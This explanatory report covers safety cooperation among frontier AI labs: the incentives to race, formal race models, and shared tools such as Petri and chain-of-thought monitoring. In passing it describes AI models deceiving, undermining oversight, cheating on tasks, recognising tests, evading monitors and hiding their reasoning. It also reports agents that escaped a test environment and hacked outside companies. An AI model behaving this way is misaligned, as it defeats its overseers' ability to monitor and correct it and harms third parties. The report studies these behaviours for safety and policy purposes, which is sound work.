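# Cooperation on Safety Techniques and Standards Among Frontier AI Labs, and Its Feasibility Before Recursive Self-Improvement

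## What labs can share, and why the timing matters

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and work for hours on a task with little supervision. They compete for customers, staff and capital, but they also share a danger, because a catastrophe that began with one company's model would affect people beyond that company's customers. Safety cooperation is anything the labs do together to make such a catastrophe less likely. It ranges from modest steps, such as publishing a training method, to demanding ones, such as agreeing on how fast to build the next model.

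The legal scholar Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, names the dangers most often at issue: models that help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, models that deceive the people overseeing them, and outsiders who gain unauthorised access to a model. Part of the risk that a lab creates by moving fast falls on everyone else. That part is a hazard externality, and a lab that weighs only its own losses will ignore it. Felstead's main worry is a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety effort because each fears losing ground to the others. (Optimists hope for a race to the top, in which rivals copy one another's safety practices because staff, customers or the public reward them.)

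### Who the labs are

In late 2026, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) are central to nearly every cooperative scheme. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks (Digi.no, *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*).

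Beyond those three, lists of frontier labs differ. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for safety work, had six members when Felstead wrote: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was not a member, but it attended the September 2026 White House meeting that produced a voluntary safety accord, along with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. No Chinese developer appears on either list. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) also lists two start-ups, Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories, among the companies building frontier models.

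Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would write the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be included in the first round of evaluations.

### Techniques and standards

A safety technique is a method for making a model behave as intended, detecting when it does not, or preventing its misuse. In one example, weak supervision, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers study this as a stand-in for a problem people may soon face, which is correcting models that are better than they are at a task. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes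 an April 2026 experiment in which two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week and a team of AI agents then reached 97%. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Such a technique is easy to share because it consists of a procedure and some code. A second lab can rerun it on its own models to see whether it works there.

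A safety standard is a written requirement for testing, safeguards or oversight that several labs apply in the same way. Some standards are law, such as Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find and report on them. Labs can also write their own standards, as they would through the planned Standards Authority. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. A standard needs several labs to comply and somebody to check that they do, whereas a technique can do good in one lab even if every other lab ignores it.

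### Six forms of cooperation

Felstead lists the main forms of direct collaboration between labs and gives a reason for each. For example, joint testing catches blind spots that only one lab has, and incident reports help other labs avoid the same mistake. The six forms can be ranked by what they usually cost a lab commercially, starting with the cheapest.

| Form | What the labs do | What a lab gives up |
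|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | Release a safety technique in enough detail for others to repeat it | Its head start on that technique. Rivals may also gain general AI ability from the finding (capability spillover). |
| Testing each other's models and reporting threats | Run their own safety tests on a rival's model (cross-lab evaluation); warn one another of incidents and near-misses | Privacy about its failures. A competitor learns where its model is weak. |
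| Common standards | Apply the same written rules for tests, safeguards and audits | The freedom to choose its own tests and, where testing must precede release, some control over the release date. |
| Pooled compute | Share chips, data centres and electricity for safety work | Machine time that could train or run its own products. |
| Joint research | Put staff from several labs on one safety problem, or build test models together | The time of scarce researchers, and some knowledge of how it builds its models. |
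| An agreed pace | Limit how fast capabilities advance, all under the same conditions | Income from earlier releases, the chance to pull ahead, and some secrecy, because the others will want to check. |

This order holds in a typical case but can reverse in a particular one. A lab that already tests strictly gives up little under a common standard, and may even gain if laxer rivals have to catch up. Pooling compute takes a lot from the lab that owns the chips, while a small lab gains overall. Under an agreed pace, the leader gives up a bigger lead and the follower gives up its chance to overtake. The ranking also doesn't reflect how much each form of cooperation improves safety. A lab gives up little by publishing a method, for example, but this achieves nothing if no other lab adopts it.

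The last rung, usually called pacing, means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping development. OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level general AI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Keeping that promise would combine the top rungs of the ladder and leave OpenAI with nothing to sell at the frontier.

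Labs can undertake the less demanding forms of cooperation directly or through a go-between. Felstead thinks a body like the Frontier Model Forum suits high-level principles, joint messages to policymakers and some exchange of information, while binding commitments and hands-on technical work need direct dealings between labs. Felstead also notes that the public knows little about how the forum's members share information, which makes the arrangement hard to judge from outside. A third party can also do some of the testing. For example, an embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a lab, which allows outside scrutiny without giving a competitor access.

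### Recursive self-improvement and the value of an early start

All of this could wait if AI development were going to keep its present speed. But development may accelerate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. The term covers two rather different situations.

In the partial form, AI systems do most of the engineering and run most of the experiments, while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. The human share of the work then caps the speed-up, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If machines did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at the old rate, the project would go ten times as fast. Anthropic has already run into a version of this limit, with human code review as the new bottleneck.

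In the full form of recursive self-improvement, AI systems design, build and train their own successors without needing people, who move to oversight and checking. The pace depends on the supply of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models) and on whatever efficiencies the systems discover.

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached full recursive self-improvement and that this was not inevitable, but that the evidence pointed towards the partial form. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Others doubt that it is so near, as the title of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* indicates.

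This affects cooperation partly because safety findings go out of date. Today one lab can publish a technique and another can repeat the work while the models involved are still in use. Even now, a result may fail to transfer to a larger model, as happened in the weak-supervision experiment. If new generations arrive faster than labs can repeat one another's work, more of what they share will concern models that are no longer in use.

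The other reason is that a small lead could become a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that two labs are three months apart, and that at a certain level of capability a lab's own AI systems make its research five times faster. In the three months before its rival reaches that level, the leader does research that would previously have taken fifteen. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap in capability is five times what it was. Bottlenecks would shrink this effect, and if compute limits the pace of research, a follower with more chips might even overtake the leader. Still, a lab near such a threshold and its competitors would have to take the possibility of a widening lead seriously.

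A growing lead makes cooperation more necessary, because there is less time to notice and correct a fault. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a related point in December 2025, when it described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. But a growing lead also makes it more tempting to break ranks, since a lab that carries on while the others hold back could take the lead, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

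A reasonable counterargument is that faster AI research can also speed up safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that well-behaved models might find solutions that people have missed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless. He changed his mind because he thinks AI agents have sped up the best alignment researchers so much that six extra months might decide the outcome. If he is right, a month of restraint is more useful late than early. But labs can only get that month if they have already agreed on who would slow down, what would trigger it, and how each would check the others.

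More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs took roughly this position in a July 2026 statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said separately that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

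### Chronology

- 2018: OpenAI publishes its charter, with the promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that nears human-level general AI first.
- 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.
- March 2025: The forum announces an information-sharing agreement among its members, as Felstead records.
- August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of safety tests on each other's models.
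- 4 June 2026: Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios.
- 28 July 2026: Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures at launch by SiliconANGLE's count.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower frontier development; Altman and Musk soon back him, Digi.no reports.
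- 29 September 2026: AI companies sign the voluntary White House Accord, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report.
- End of 2026 or early 2027: Target date for launching the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Three open questions

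Cooperation between labs does not necessarily lower the risk of catastrophe. A shared safety finding can make a rival's model more capable as well as safer, and a slowdown that binds only the careful labs could let the least careful take the lead.

Rivals may not be willing to share. Every form of sharing requires a company to give something to its competitors, and the companies with the most to offer often have the most to lose. Some forms may also conflict with competition law, which limits what rivals can agree to.

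A lab can publish a safety method this week, but it may not have time to help build a standards body or a way of checking that a rival has really slowed down. That depends on how soon AI systems take over the work of building their successors. Anthropic points out that governments needed decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms-control treaties.

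## Why rivals hold back, and what models of the race show

Suppose two labs each choose either to be careful, by testing thoroughly and sharing what they learn, or to hurry. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both hurry, each earns 1, because neither gets ahead and both sell riskier products. If only one hurries, it takes the market and earns 4, while the careful lab earns 0. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters. A lab does better by hurrying whether it expects its rival to be careful (4 rather than 3) or to hurry (1 rather than 0). So both hurry and earn 1, although both would have preferred 3.

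Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and many people at the labs, including those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", see their situation in much the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026 executives were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

### When the shared danger changes the game

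The example leaves out a catastrophe that would hit both labs. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, adds that possibility. Two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. A side that builds it either keeps control of it and wins, or loses control and brings ruin on both. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing to the rival −10, ruin −90, and a pause by both sides 0 to each.

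If the chance of ruin is 5%, building alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. This is more than the 0 from a joint pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone is worth 8 − 18 = −10, and a side that trusts its rival to pause will want to pause too. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of ruin passes W/(W + |D|), where W is the value of winning and D the value of ruin. The threshold is 10% with these numbers.

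A stag hunt needs no penalties to keep an agreement going, but each side must be sure that the other will pause, because pausing alone is still a mistake. At a 20% chance of ruin, a side whose rival is building gets −18 if it builds too (with even odds of winning) and −26 if it pauses. The risk of ruin accounts for 18 of the loss either way, so it gives that side no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the fear of coming second makes rivals deploy as if the danger were absent, no matter how large it is.

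How bad ruin looks also depends on who is judging it. A person or a country might well rate it nine times as bad as winning is good. A company can lose no more than it owns, so in purely financial terms human extinction is no worse for it than bankruptcy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that companies may give too little weight to disasters that cause more damage than they could pay for. A lab that considers only its commercial interests is therefore closer to the prisoner's dilemma than its own staff are.

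### What makes cooperation rational

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked what would have to change for a self-interested lab to cooperate. By cooperating they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety; the labs still compete on everything else. Let p be the probability that a lab gives to its rival cooperating. Cooperation is rational for it when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

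Here a is what the lab earns if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it exploits a cooperative rival, and d if neither cooperates. Outsiders or the labs themselves can influence each of the five terms. A higher p means more trust in the rival. The table changes the other four terms one after another, starting from the example at the top of this section.

| Factor | Change, added to those above it | How likely the rival's cooperation must be |
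|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | None | No probability is high enough |
| Low advantage | Outrunning a careful rival earns 2, not 4 | Above 50% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone earns 0.5, not 0 | Above 33% |
| Shared downside | If both hurry, each earns 0.75, not 1 | Above 20% |
| Shared upside | If both take care, each earns 4, not 3 | Above 11% |

In the first row, trust does not help, because a lab that is certain its rival will behave well still gains by exploiting it. Once the payoffs change, even a fairly suspicious lab can rationally cooperate. Other industries have made this kind of change. Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make a safety failure expensive for the company that causes it.

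Trust between labs can also build on itself or collapse, because a lab that sees a rival trust it less has reason to trust that rival less in return. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested human players, lends this some support. In the two-player form of the game, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes it, a safe move takes a company forward by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The leader at the end wins a prize, and every unsafe move adds to the company's risk of losing everything. In the experiment, a rival's unsafe move in one round strongly predicted a player's unsafe move in the next, while the player's own previous move predicted almost nothing. Players risked only their own winnings, though, so the game can't show how people behave when one company's mistake ruins everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against racing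 on the ground that it makes opponents more likely to race too.

Repetition makes cooperation easier. Labs that deal with each other year after year can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad. But Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid AI progress would make the game more like a single round, with no later rounds in which to retaliate. Recursive self-improvement could therefore weaken the incentive to cooperate as well as shorten the time for arranging it. (All of this assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first. Latecomers sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research, and then there is less reason to hurry.)

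### More racers, more risk

Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

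If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. When μ and the enmity e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity brings two teams to full safety. In this model, if two teams with an enmity of 1 can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

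In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Past a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects reaching human-level general AI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out suffers any catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. But in the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors slow down too.

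### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026) quantifies the pressure to hurry in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It has three labs, and in the racing case each uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

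Every month of running a model at a given level of capability carries some risk, and so does every step up to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks. A slower lab therefore reaches each level knowing more, but it also spends more months exposed. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay lowers the overall risk.

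A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If none happens, each lab keeps its basic value and one of them wins a commercial prize worth three times that value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Now suppose that a lab considers arriving one month later. Let V be the amount by which a month's delay at every lab would reduce the total hazard (the monthly danger rates added up over the period). The lab's own research produces only one Nth of that hazard, where N is the number of labs, so its delay gains it V/N. Against that it has two costs:

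- Its profits come a month later, which costs r, the monthly discount rate. Gan uses 0.25%.
- Its chance of the prize falls. How strongly the prize depends on timing is κ, here 0.075, so with three labs the chance falls by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value (π = 0.5), which makes winning it worth 1.5 times a lab's expected payoff. The lost chance therefore costs 2.5% of that payoff. In symbols, this is κ(N−1)π/N.

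The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

If a common rule slows all three labs by the same amount, the labs as a group get the whole of V, and each lab's odds of winning the prize stay the same. The only remaining loss comes from the discount rate, so the group accepts any month of delay for which V is at least 0.25%. A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it is at least 33 times as useful as that minimum.

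In Gan's model, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 6%. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each lab still counted only its own share of the hazard, the probability would be 12%. Removing the contest first therefore closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or about 91% of the gap. If the labs count their full hazard first, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so Gan also gives the average of the two shares, 65%.

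### What the labs could gain without slowing down together

The labs have not agreed to anything close to a 69-month takeoff. The same model also gives results for more modest cooperation.

| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Safety research becomes twice as productive | 95% | 44% |
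| Every lab puts 25% of its compute into safety | 75% | 54% |
| One lab alone slows to the common-rule level | 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 6% |

Sharing safety methods comes closest to the second and third rows, since a good method from one lab makes every lab's safety work more productive. If the labs had kept to their old speed, a 25% improvement would have cut the risk from 75% to 63%. But safer AI models make going faster less dangerous, so each lab speeds up and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the speedup cancels 26–34% of the risk reduction.

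That still leaves roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the benefit. If sharing could double the productivity of safety research, it would help slightly more than a common rule that delayed everyone by up to a year. Nobody knows whether sharing could come close to doubling it. Still, the model supports continuing to share safety methods while the labs argue about speed, though it suggests they won't get the full benefit.

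A requirement to spend more on safety runs into the same problem. Racing labs that put a quarter of all their compute into safety research still face a 53.6% risk. The same safety share would bring the risk down to 4.1% under a common rule on speed. Gan uses this result to argue that the voluntary White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, will not slow the race. However, the labs in this result put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into capability research, which leaves none for customers. This is possible in the model because a lab's payoff doesn't include money earned from customers during takeoff. Real labs need that money to pay for chips, so the true rebound may well be smaller.

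One lab acting alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Its two rivals also slow down, but only from 50% to 35% research. Gan's formulas imply that the careful lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in eighty, since it would arrive some four years after the others. If it cut research only to 10%, the risk would fall to 68%, a reduction 30% as large as the same cut at all three labs would achieve. Gan is also less sure than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that one lab's restraint leads others to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is large compared with the labs' basic value, and otherwise they may speed up.

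The most surprising result is that labs would have no incentive to race if they all published every capability finding immediately. No lab could get ahead of the others. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each would have reason to consider all the danger it added. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. This is surprising because capability spillover is usually considered a drawback of sharing.

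Openness would slow the race only if the labs gave up nearly all their secrets, because a delay in publishing restores a head start and private research gives each lab a reason to speed up again. That would be a much larger sacrifice than an agreed slowdown. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, whom the model leaves out.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements by Gan. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The 8.3% hurdle is therefore partly a product of the scenario. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5–10%, far below the 75% starting figure. Gan also works through a lower starting figure of 25%. In that case, a racing lab's hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle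 under a common rule, and the contest explains less than half of the gap in risk on average.

The model's simplifications also matter. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout takeoff, so it cannot react when a rival speeds up. Safety effort stays fixed unless Gan changes it by hand, there are no foreign competitors, and the danger ends when takeoff does. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because a lab will accept less delay than the group would as long as it bears only part of the danger it creates and gains from being first.

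In one of Gan's checks, which keeps κ the same, racing labs put 33% of compute into capability research when takeoff lasts 36 months and 95%, the most the model allows, when it lasts 9 or 12 months. Each month at a dangerous level of capability is riskier in a short takeoff, so getting through quickly looks more attractive. Labs would therefore resist restraint more strongly if recursive self-improvement were faster.

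### When restraint can hold without a rule

Real labs watch and respond to one another, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this behavior. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety line, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the line. Pacing means that the firms move up along the line together.

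A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest case, where the monthly danger is the same at any height above the line, two cutoffs decide what happens:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. The danger is too small to make up for the growth that pacing gives up.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
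- Above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer stable, since a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it believes the other will too. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing, and that loss is enough to stop it from slowing down first.

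In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes an agreement on pacing easier to keep. When the safety line rises faster, firms that pace can also move faster, so they give up less growth by staying safe. This conflicts less than it seems to with Gan's finding that better safety research speeds up the race, because in both models firms use some of the benefit of safety research to move faster.

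Secrecy works against restraint because a lab that keeps its newest model internal for some time can break away from pacing and build a lead before its rivals see the model and respond. In the middle band, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Below the band, pacing fails even with full openness, while above the band it can survive any delay.

This looks like the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. In their model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. For real labs, knowing that a rival is holding back probably helps, and knowing that it has nearly caught up may hurt, but the same inspection will often reveal both.

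An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds each firm's doubt about whether its rival is rational. The paper starts from a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In this model, a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race forever, and with high trust two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, better monitoring can backfire for a while, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

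### The race to the top

All these models assume that profit is companies' only motive. Askell and colleagues made the same assumption to study a bad case, but they did not find it plausible, and they warned that treating companies this way can help make it true. Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy on the belief that competition can also reward companies for being careful. The fullest recent statement of this belief is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

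The mechanism Amodei describes works mainly through hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. In the opening example, this all raises the 0 that a lab gets for being careful alone and lowers the 4 that a hasty lab gets. If the rewards are large enough, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

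Most of the evidence comes from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the conclusion and gives no count of how often rivals followed. Outsiders can observe one case. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and later that month the accord asked each of its six signatories to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator. This sequence fits a race to the top, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's example was the cause. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, which gave everyone a new reason to want outside checks.

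Amodei concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that a safety-minded lab has the most influence when it leads, although leading also speeds up the whole field. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) presents the strategy as building the most powerful AI first so that a careful lab sets the norms. Amodei rejects this reading. The essay describes what commercial pressure did to earlier mottos such as Google's "don't be evil", but it recommends holding idealists to their ideals rather than becoming cynical.

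Amodei also now wants legislation with speed limits, which suggests that he doesn't expect recruits and customers alone to slow frontier development. He is probably right. A job candidate can easily see whether a lab publishes its safety methods or lets outsiders test its models, and can choose an employer accordingly. It is much harder to notice that a lab held back a model for six months, and its rivals will have used that time to get ahead.

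## Sharing safety methods

Other labs benefit from a published safety method only once it works on their own models, and they can rarely get it working from the paper alone.

### What has to move

Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is an example of a safety method that one lab can share with others. To test by hand whether a model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals, a researcher has to invent a company, write its emails, build simulated tools, run the model and read the transcripts, according to Anthropic. With Petri, the researcher writes a short instruction called a seed. An AI auditor then makes up a scenario and plays it out with the model over several turns, and an AI judge scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* reports that researchers ran 111 seeds on 14 frontier models for the first release and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight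 and help for people with harmful aims.

To adopt a safety method such as Petri, a second lab needs the written explanation, the public code and the data. Petri's data consists of seeds, which describe test scenarios, and scoring rules, not training examples. Under the scoring rule for jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help scores 8 to 10. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios.

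Know-how is harder to share. Models sometimes realise that they are being tested, and their behaviour then reveals little about what they would do elsewhere. Writing scenarios that models don't recognise as tests takes experience, and Anthropic has gradually built some of that experience into the software. According to Anthropic, version 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with a model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and real scaffold (the software that lets it use tools). This also helps labs adapt the tool, since each lab uses different instructions and software with its models and can privately plug its own into an open tool.

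Anthropic says it has used Petri, an open-source tool for automated safety audits, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, built some of its tests of Sonnet 4.5 with an early version. Petri was also used in a collaboration with OpenAI (The Decoder, *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*). In May 2026 Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so rivals that adopt it no longer have to rely on a competitor to maintain it.

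Training methods are harder to transfer than tests. A lab adopting another lab's method has to know what the training rewarded, how the other lab built its data and which settings it used. The adopting lab then has to train one of its own models with the method and check that nothing else got worse.

### A joint paper on readable reasoning

The best-known joint publication by researchers at competing labs is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025). Its contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and several outside organizations, though they wrote as individuals.

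Their subject was the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. A second AI system can read this text and flag signs of trouble. Models have often written something like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. On hard problems a model needs the text as working memory, because it can work through a long series of steps only by writing them down and reading them back. On easier problems it tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't need to, so there is a much weaker guarantee that the reasoning will appear in the text.

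Korbak and colleagues warned that labs could lose this view into their models. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. New designs might let models reason in streams of numbers, without words. The paper had three requests for developers:

- Build standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning.
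- Publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.
- Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Tests of chain-of-thought monitorability came quickly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) includes a prompt that lets any capable model score reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). OpenAI published a larger set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that in practical settings a monitor that reads the reasoning catches more than one that sees only actions.

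OpenAI followed the second request when it had unfavorable results to report. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The system card, which The Stack quotes, describes Astra's reasoning as shorter and more often empty or nearly empty.

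OpenAI released Astra anyway. It judged Astra better aligned than the previous model, and it added monitoring wherever outside customers use Astra with tools. OpenAI also wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that it did not define the limit. So OpenAI considered monitorability, as the joint paper had asked, but outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

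Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both co-wrote the paper and then disagreed in public about Astra. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Greenblatt found it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed to solve hard competition problems without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki answered that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

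Labs have also accidentally broken the rule against rewarding reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected two earlier models. Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the same problem had affected the training of several released OpenAI models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out subtler effects.

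The joint paper explains why training pressure on a model's reasoning is risky, but not how to find that pressure in a large training system. One check is to change only the reasoning in a sample of training episodes and see whether the reward changes. Redwood guessed that a fairly reliable safeguard would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks to set up. One lab could easily teach another these techniques.

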